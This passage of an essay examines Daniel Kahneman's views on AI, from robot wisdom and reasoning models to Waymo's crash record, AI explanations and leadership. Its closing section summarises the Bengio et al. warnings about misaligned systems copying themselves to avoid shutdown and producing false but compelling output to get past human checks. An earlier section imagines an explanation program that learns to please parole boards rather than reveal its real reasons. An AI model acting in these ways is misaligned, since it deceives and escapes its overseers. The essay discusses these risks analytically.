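Kahneman had encountered a related problem in his research on happiness. He distinguished the experiencing self, which lives through events, from the remembering self, which keeps a story about them. He told Fridman that people take vacations largely to make memories, and would probably choose a different vacation if they knew that a drug would erase their memory of it afterward. He gave up the research because he couldn't reconcile what makes the two selves happy. A program that learns from people's choices would serve the remembering self, and removing the noise wouldn't show whether it should.

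### Emotion and wisdom

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, had told the conference that humans would always prefer emotional contact with other humans. Kahneman thought this was "probably wrong". He said that a robot with an expressive, baby-shaped face would make people feel very emotional, and that AI already read faces better than people did. He imagined that many old people would rather be looked after by a friendly, always pleasant robot with a name and a personality than by their children.

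LeCun's claim was about everyone and for all time, so Kahneman needed only some exceptions to refute it, and old people are plausible ones. His evidence was thin, though. A moving face shows that a robot can stir feelings, and good face-reading means that it can recognize them, but neither shows that people would choose the robot over a daughter. Their choice would also depend on the alternatives, so picking a robot over an exhausted relative, or over nobody, would be little evidence about robots.

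Kahneman ended by recalling a question from a well-known novelist, who was planning a book about a love triangle between two humans and a robot and wanted to know how the robot would differ from the people. He answered that it would be better at statistical reasoning and less drawn to stories, have more emotional intelligence, and be wiser. "Wisdom is breadth," he said, equating it with broad framing, which means considering a decision together with many others instead of alone.

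Many people refuse a coin toss that would win them $200 or lose them $100, because they would hate to lose the $100. Over 100 such tosses, the expected gain is $5,000 and the chance of losing any money is less than 1 in 2,000. Someone who considers each small gamble alone will keep refusing good ones, while a machine can easily apply one policy to all of them.

The published text is a little firmer here than the speech. In the rough transcript, Kahneman doesn't see how a robot that has learned enough could fail to be wiser than people, whereas in print the robot "will be wiser".

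A Digitopoly reader objected that a robot would have refused to let a taxi or truck in Las Vegas carry bleeding passengers without seatbelts. Kahneman could have replied that such a robot frames too narrowly, because it considers the seatbelt rule and ignores the passengers' injuries. But a robot that considered both would still have to give the injuries more weight. Broad framing adds considerations without ranking them, so Kahneman's account of wisdom depends on his claim about evaluation.

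### What AI lacked

Kahneman was much less impressed by the machines of his own day. *Why Daniel Kahneman Is Really Excited About AI* (Leaf, 2017) reports a talk Kahneman gave in January 2017 about AlphaGo, the program that had beaten one of the world's best Go players. He called Go a game of intuition and said AI seemed to be mimicking the intuitive skills of System 1. This struck him as remarkable because he thought the logic of System 2 was much easier to program.

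By 2020 Kahneman was stressing what AI lacked. He told Fridman that deep learning was more like a System 1 product, since it matched patterns and anticipated what came next. He said it couldn't reason and had no way to represent causality or meaning. Translation programs did a very good job but "really don't know what they're talking about". To understand its words, he thought, a machine would need grounding, which meant connecting them to the world through perception. It might not need a body, because even a completely paralyzed person could learn a lot. He said AI was "very far" from general intelligence, the ability to do anything people can do.

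That December he spoke at *AI Debate 2* (2020), an online event where several speakers wanted to combine neural networks with symbolic logic. His talk, "System 1 is not non-symbolic", argued against equating the networks with System 1 and the logic with System 2. According to the transcript in HackerNoon's *Artificial Intelligence Drawing Inspiration From Human Capabilities*, he said that System 1 includes knowledge of language and a model of the world. He noted that most events are neither expected nor surprising, but that people are surprised immediately and effortlessly when something abnormal happens. He argued that this is possible only if System 1 already has a sense of what normally leads to what, and concluded that common sense and causality belong to System 1.

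This corrects the loose comparison he had made when speaking to Fridman. If causality belongs to System 1, the deep learning of 2020 lacked part of System 1 as well as System 2. Others at the event shared his doubts. According to VentureBeat's *Leading computer scientists debate the next steps for AI in 2021*, the computer scientist Yejin Choi said common sense was a fundamental missing piece and that "GPT-4, -5, or -6 may not cut it".

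These remarks are consistent with what he said in Toronto, where he was talking about any machine that people might ever build. In 2020 he was talking about the ones they had built so far. He told Fridman that every problem is probably like chess in the end, and that the question is how long the transition takes. He also liked LeCun's image of mountains, in which researchers can see the next peak or two but don't know how many lie behind them.

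In 2017 Kahneman spoke as if AI needed only enough data, but in 2020 he thought that some problems required something else. The two positions are consistent only if "eventually" allows for new methods as well as more data.

### Reasoning since 2020

The first gap on Kahneman's list, reasoning, has closed. Developers now train language models, often by rewarding correct final answers, to work through a problem in many written steps before answering. Like System 2 thinking, this process is slow and sequential, and it takes more computation than a quick reply.

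Mathematics offers the clearest evidence. On May 20, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved a conjecture about a question that Paul Erdős posed in 1946: among *n* points in a plane, how many pairs can be exactly one unit apart? Erdős showed that points in a grid give slightly more than *n* pairs, and he conjectured that no arrangement does much better. In symbols, the maximum would be n^(1+o(1)), where the extra part of the exponent shrinks toward zero as *n* grows. The model proved that for some fixed ε > 0 there are ever larger sets of points with at least

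n^(1+ε)

such pairs. The number of pairs per point therefore grows at least as fast as n^ε, whereas Erdős expected it to grow more slowly than any fixed power of *n*.

Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, notes that the paper disproving the unit distance conjecture has no human co-authors, though people ran the model and verified the proof. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026), a group of mathematicians simplify the proof and say that the model produced the original mathematics "in one shot". People then used another AI tool to improve the exposition.

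The mathematical tools were not new, though their use on this problem apparently was. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, said in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* (2026) that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming". This limits the model's claim to originality but does not count against its reasoning. Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, said that AI systems can work for longer and on harder problems "without getting overwhelmed". Kahneman defined System 2 by mental effort, and people have a limited supply of it, so this is an advantage in the kind of thinking he had found missing.

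OpenAI used an internal model, but a later experiment made substantial progress using Gemini 3.1 Pro without internet access. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a system of many AI agents that worked on the problem for 15 rounds, carrying partial results, objections and failed attempts from each round into the next. The system independently arrived at the central structure of OpenAI's solution.

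Kahneman seemed surprised when Fridman told him that LeCun thought neural networks could learn to reason without a major change in design. LeCun was closer to the truth, since today's reasoning models are still neural networks and developers got them to reason mainly through further training.

### The absurd-mistakes test

Kahneman suggested a test that comes closer than a geometry proof to showing whether a machine knows what a coffee mug is. At the 2021 conference where he showed the B and the 13, someone asked him for a modern version of the Turing test, which a machine passes if people can't tell its conversation from a human's. He proposed that the system should avoid absurd mistakes. It could make the mistakes that people make, but not the ones that people find funny. He wondered whether there was a finite list of such mistakes that researchers could work through.

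*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) is something like that list. It has 544 prompts in 20 categories, and the prompts were chosen for being simple, relatable and shocking to get wrong. In one, the model has to count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in families of four close variants, so the exam can measure whether a model succeeds reliably or only sometimes.

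The five best models answered 96 to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single attempt. When they had to succeed every time across a family, their average fell to 85.8%. Chance alone would produce much of that drop, since a model that is right 97% of the time and errs at random will get four answers in a row right about 89% of the time. Each of the five also succeeded at least once in every family. Their failures look more like noise than a fixed inability, which makes them less strange by Kahneman's standards than a mistake a model repeats every time.

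The exam isn't quite Kahneman's test, because it also counts mistakes that a person might make, such as miscounting mugs. Still, Kelly and colleagues found that 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, and that extra reasoning time helped much less with perception than with text and symbols. Grounding, which Kahneman had tied to perception, has improved less than reasoning.

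## Trust, leadership and the risks of advanced AI

In *Daniel Kahneman: 'Clearly AI is going to win'* (2021), an interview with Tim Adams of the British newspaper The Observer, Kahneman discussed how people would cope with AI. Adams asked him whether voters had elected Donald Trump and Boris Johnson in a backlash against an increasingly complex world, and whether more populism would follow. Kahneman replied that he had learned never to make forecasts and wasn't sure that anyone could. But he thought massive disruption very likely, because the technology was developing rapidly, "possibly exponentially", while "people are linear". He said that AI was clearly going to win and that it was "not even close".

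In the printed interview, the newspaper inserted the words "against human intelligence" in brackets after "win". They are a reasonable guess at his meaning, but Adams had just asked about a backlash, so Kahneman may have meant that AI would win against people's resistance to it. He gave no date and didn't say what would count as winning, which makes the claim hard to test. He was more interested in how people would adjust, a problem he left to his children and grandchildren.

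Earlier in the interview, while discussing the pandemic, he had said that people find exponential change almost impossible to grasp because they experience a more or less linear world. Something that doubles every year grows from 1 to 2 in the first year and reaches 1,024 after ten years, but someone who expects the same increase every year will predict 11. Foresight would solve only part of the problem, because a radiologist who correctly predicts that a machine will soon be better at reading scans still has to find other work.

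### Driverless cars

Kahneman told Adams that people accept far less risk from artificial things than from natural ones, and gave the example of vaccines and the diseases they prevent. He thought people were less tolerant of risk from AI partly because its mistakes look "completely foolish to humans, or almost evil". Driverless cars would therefore have to be much more than "a lot safer" than human drivers before people accepted them.

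Driverless cars have now driven enough to test this. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, publishes its crash record and compares it with an estimate for average human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver. The table gives approximate crash counts, some calculated from the company's percentages.

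| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | How many times fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone killed or seriously injured | 58 | 3 | 19 |
| Any reported injury | 1,020 | 180 | 6 |
| Pedestrian injured | 93 | 7 | 13 |
| Cyclist injured | 65 | 9 | 7 |

Waymo calculated these figures itself, though it has to report its crashes to federal regulators, and Quartz (2026) notes that the research has been peer-reviewed. The cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance, so the figures can't be extended to country roads in snow. Three serious crashes is also a small number, and luck may have kept it low. But if the true average were eight, the cars would still have about one-seventh as many such crashes as people.

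The pedestrian figure is relevant to a conversation Kahneman had on the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2020. He was fairly optimistic that cars could predict what pedestrians would do, since anything one vehicle learns is shared with all of them. He also thought a car could predict people's actions without understanding them, as a chess program predicts moves. Fridman, who had watched hundreds of hours of video of people crossing roads, described a kind of negotiation in which pedestrians look away as they step out, to make the driver stop. Kahneman conceded that the problem was a lot harder if a car needed a model of the human mind. Engineers seem to have largely solved the problem in the cities where Waymo operates.

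Americans are still wary of driverless cars. In a February 2026 Pew Research Center survey, 71% said they would be uncomfortable riding in one, and only 7% said they would be very or extremely comfortable (Bishop, 2026, *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car*). In Los Angeles County, where Waymo's cars have driven 67 million miles, most residents doubt that such services are safe (*USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars*, 2026). In 2025, the American Automobile Association found that the share of US drivers who would trust a self-driving vehicle had risen from 9% to 13% (Puma, *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists*).

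This is what Kahneman predicted, but it doesn't show that his reason was right. He was talking about people who know that the cars are safer, and many of those surveyed may not know or believe it. YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving cars?* found in November 2026 that most Londoners were uncomfortable with the cars but tended to think they would "one day" be as safe as human-driven ones. Better evidence comes from a 2020 experiment that compared AI and human drivers with matching safety records. According to *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (2026), equal safety was far from enough, and people wanted the machine to be substantially safer.

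Even that doesn't necessarily mean that people hold machines to a stricter standard. Most drivers think they are better than average, an error that psychologists call illusory superiority and that Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan discuss in *How safe is safe enough?* (2021). Someone who believes he crashes half as often as the average driver will see no benefit in a car that is less than twice as safe as average. He holds the car to the same standard as himself but overrates his own driving. To refuse a car with 19 times fewer serious crashes for this reason, though, he would have to overrate his driving enormously.

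Kahneman's point about foolish-looking mistakes fits an episode that Slotkin (2026) describes in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*. A power cut darkened traffic signals across a third of San Francisco in December 2025, and videos spread of Waymo cars stopped at intersections with their hazard lights blinking. None of the cars crashed, and nobody was hurt. On an average day, about 115 Americans die in crashes involving human drivers, and most of those deaths don't make the national news.

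People may accept a lower safety standard for driverless cars as they get used to them. Batur and Pendyala, in *America meets the self-driving car*, surveyed 8,567 American adults in early 2026 and found that 72% of those who had ridden in a driverless car would be comfortable riding alone in one, compared with 21% of the rest. Some of that gap must come from who chooses to ride, since people who dread the cars avoid them, and riders are also younger, richer and better educated. If even part of it comes from the ride itself, the safety factor that people demand will fall as the cars spread. Safety isn't the only obstacle. Jervis (2026), in *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars*, reports that Britons' greatest fear about the cars is job losses, a fear that a better crash record won't reduce.

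### Explanations as stories

Kahneman told Fridman that a device that can't explain itself is a "major, major difficulty". For example, he said programs were clearly better than judges at predicting who would violate parole, but people didn't want to trust the programs because they couldn't give their reasoning.

When Fridman asked whether humans can explain themselves, Kahneman said no. He said people think they can because reasons occur to them as soon as someone asks, but he believed that in most cases these reasons have very little to do with why people believe what they do. He had also said at the Council on Foreign Relations in 2017 that people's reasons are often explanations and not causes. If so, those who reject a parole program because it doesn't explain its decisions are comparing it with a judge whose reasons may be partly invented.

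Fridman suggested that an AI might therefore only need to tell a convincing story. Kahneman saw some merit in this. He said the objective of an explanation is to tell a story that people will accept, and that the story must have some elements of truth to be "robustly acceptable".

This is a plausible description of how people use explanations, but a dangerous goal for designers. Suppose a parole program relies mainly on a prisoner's home neighborhood, and a second program writes the explanations and learns which ones parole boards accept. It will learn that boards favor explanations that cite missed appointments. If the prisoner did miss two appointments, the explanation will be accurate about that, but he will waste his appeal disputing something that made no difference to the result. As the second program gets better at writing explanations that boards accept, their acceptance reveals less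 about how the first program works.

Explanations also help people catch errors, but only if they name the facts that changed the result. An auditor can check a program's explanation by deleting the missed appointments from the file and running the program again. If the score stays the same, an explanation that cited them was wrong. Nobody can run this test on a judge, because the judge will remember the case. Machines could therefore meet a higher standard of explanation than people do if their buyers insist on it, and a rule with two variables meets it automatically.

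### Working with machines

Kahneman expected the partnership that many people hope for between humans and machines to be brief. He told Fridman that wherever the two interact, the human "will be superfluous within a fairly short time", because a machine good enough to be a real help may soon not need the person. His example was chess, where programs such as Stockfish and AlphaZero no longer need human help, although Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, once said that a human and a machine together would beat everybody.

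The transcripts don't make clear whether Kahneman then said that every problem is "probably in the end" like chess, a remark credited to him earlier when discussing his 2020 views. Swell AI's *Transcript for Daniel Kahneman*, which uses machine-generated speaker labels, attributes the remark to Fridman. But less than a minute later it also attributes the end of one of Kahneman's sentences to Fridman, so its labels don't establish who made the remark.

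Some arithmetic shows how a partner can become worse than superfluous. Suppose that a machine makes yes-or-no decisions, and that a human reviewer catches half of its mistakes but also overturns 5% of its correct answers. If the machine gets 100 cases in 1,000 wrong, the reviewer fixes 50 and spoils 45, a small gain. If a better machine gets only 20 wrong, the same reviewer fixes 10 and spoils 49. In general the reviewer helps only when

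c × e > f × (1 − e)

where *e* is the machine's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that the reviewer catches, and *f* the share of its correct answers that the reviewer overturns. With these numbers, the reviewer does harm once the machine's error rate falls below about 9%.

The formula also shows that Kahneman's conclusion fails when a reviewer steps in only for a real "broken leg", in Meehl's sense. She will overturn almost no correct answers, so she remains useful however good the machine gets. Such cases arise in bail hearings but not in chess, where the person and the machine both see the whole board. Kahneman himself told Fridman that Go is endlessly complicated but very constrained, and that the real world has fewer constraints and many more potential surprises.

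Kahneman allowed that people could solve some problems a machine couldn't. The machine would then have to recognize that it was in trouble and call a human, which he thought would be very difficult to program into a machine that didn't understand the problem. The San Francisco power cut tested such a system. Waymo's cars treated the dead signals as four-way stops and sometimes asked a remote team for confirmation. Slotkin writes that they got through more than 7,000 dark intersections. The cars did detect when they needed confirmation, but they sent so many requests at once that the team couldn't keep up. The system was limited by the number of people available to respond, and keeping enough staff for a rare emergency is expensive.

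People may want a human in charge even when the statistics favor the machine. Three quarters of the Americans Batur and Pendyala surveyed wanted to be able to take manual control of a driverless car if something went wrong. Those who had ridden in one were much more comfortable with the technology but just as likely to want this control.

### Leaders

Kahneman expected machines to compete with people at the top of organizations too. He told Adams that there were "rather frightening scenarios" about leadership, and asked what would happen to human leaders once an AI demonstrably had far better business judgment. He was reluctant to forecast, but in August 2022 he said that in "a decade or two" it might be possible to build an AI that evaluates complicated business proposals at least as well as a CEO, according to Bloomberg Línea's *AI Will One Day Make Better Decisions than CEOs*.

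He reasoned that AI learns and accumulates information faster than any individual. But learning needs feedback, and decisions about proposals provide little. A company that turns down a proposal never finds out how it would have done, and a proposal it accepts may take years to succeed or fail. CEOs have the same problem, so by Kahneman and Klein's conditions their intuitions deserve little trust. An AI could therefore outperform them by being more consistent, even if it isn't very good.

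It would be hard to prove that an AI had better business judgment than a CEO. Suppose that the CEO is right about 60% of proposals and the AI about 65%, and that their mistakes are unrelated. Showing the difference reliably would take roughly 1,500 decisions, or more than 70 years for a company that considers 20 major proposals a year. An AI might have better judgment long before this was "demonstrably true", and leaders who wanted to resist it could keep saying, accurately, that nobody had shown it.

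Kahneman thought leaders would resist AI. He told Bloomberg Línea that people who stand to lose from a change fight harder than those who stand to gain, because of what he called loss aversion. He expected the public to side with the leaders, because people like leaders who decide quickly and on instinct. He also expected better procedures to take hold below the top first, since the people at the top want to remain free to follow their own intuitions. Those people usually decide what their company buys, which gives them more power to resist than an underwriter has. But a competitor that uses AI and does better could still force them to adopt it.

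### Extreme risks

When Fridman asked whether human-level or superhuman AI excited or scared him, Kahneman said he found it fascinating, exciting and "also terrifying". He didn't say what terrified him. He added that he wouldn't be around to see it and that predictions about it were silly.

Three years later he put his name to a much more specific warning, *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), as one of 24 authors, most of them AI researchers. The Center for Human-Compatible AI dates the paper to October 24, 2023, when Kahneman was still alive. *Science* published a later version, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio et al., 2024), on May 20, 2024, after his death.

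Bengio and colleagues write that AI systems could outperform people in many critical fields within the current decade or the next. Companies are trying to build systems that plan and act on their own, but nobody knows how to make such systems reliably pursue the goals their developers intend. A capable system with the wrong goal might gain people's trust, acquire money, influence decision-makers and copy itself to other computers to avoid being stopped. Bengio and colleagues write that people could irreversibly lose control of AI systems, and that the worst outcomes include human extinction.

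*Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* calls on companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. It says governments should require developers to register their most advanced systems and report incidents, let regulators test models before release, and hold developers liable for harm that they could have foreseen and prevented. It also says governments should be ready to license or halt the development of exceptionally capable systems. The version in *Science* adds a call for policies that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capabilities, according to the University of Oxford's *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks*. Governments would then not need to forecast AI progress, which Kahneman thought nobody could do.

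Kahneman's signature shows that he endorsed the paper, but not which points he contributed or how likely he thought extinction was. When he spoke to Adams and Bloomberg Línea, he worried about people being displaced by machines that work well, whereas the paper is mostly about machines that pursue the wrong goals.

Two of the paper's points are in tension with things Kahneman had said. Bengio and colleagues warn that more capable systems can get past human checks by producing "false but compelling output". A program might learn to do this if its explanations only had to be acceptable. The paper also describes how people could lose control of AI even if the systems did not scheme. Companies, governments and armies may have to hand over more decisions and cut back on human checking as AI becomes faster and cheaper than human workers, because they would otherwise lose to rivals that did so.

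Kahneman had spent years urging organizations to hand decisions over to algorithms. The decisions he had in mind, such as setting an insurance premium or predicting who will skip bail, were narrow, and an organization could compare an algorithm's results with those of the people it replaced. But an organization that hands over a thousand such decisions, one at a time and each for good reason, may no longer have anyone who could resume making them.
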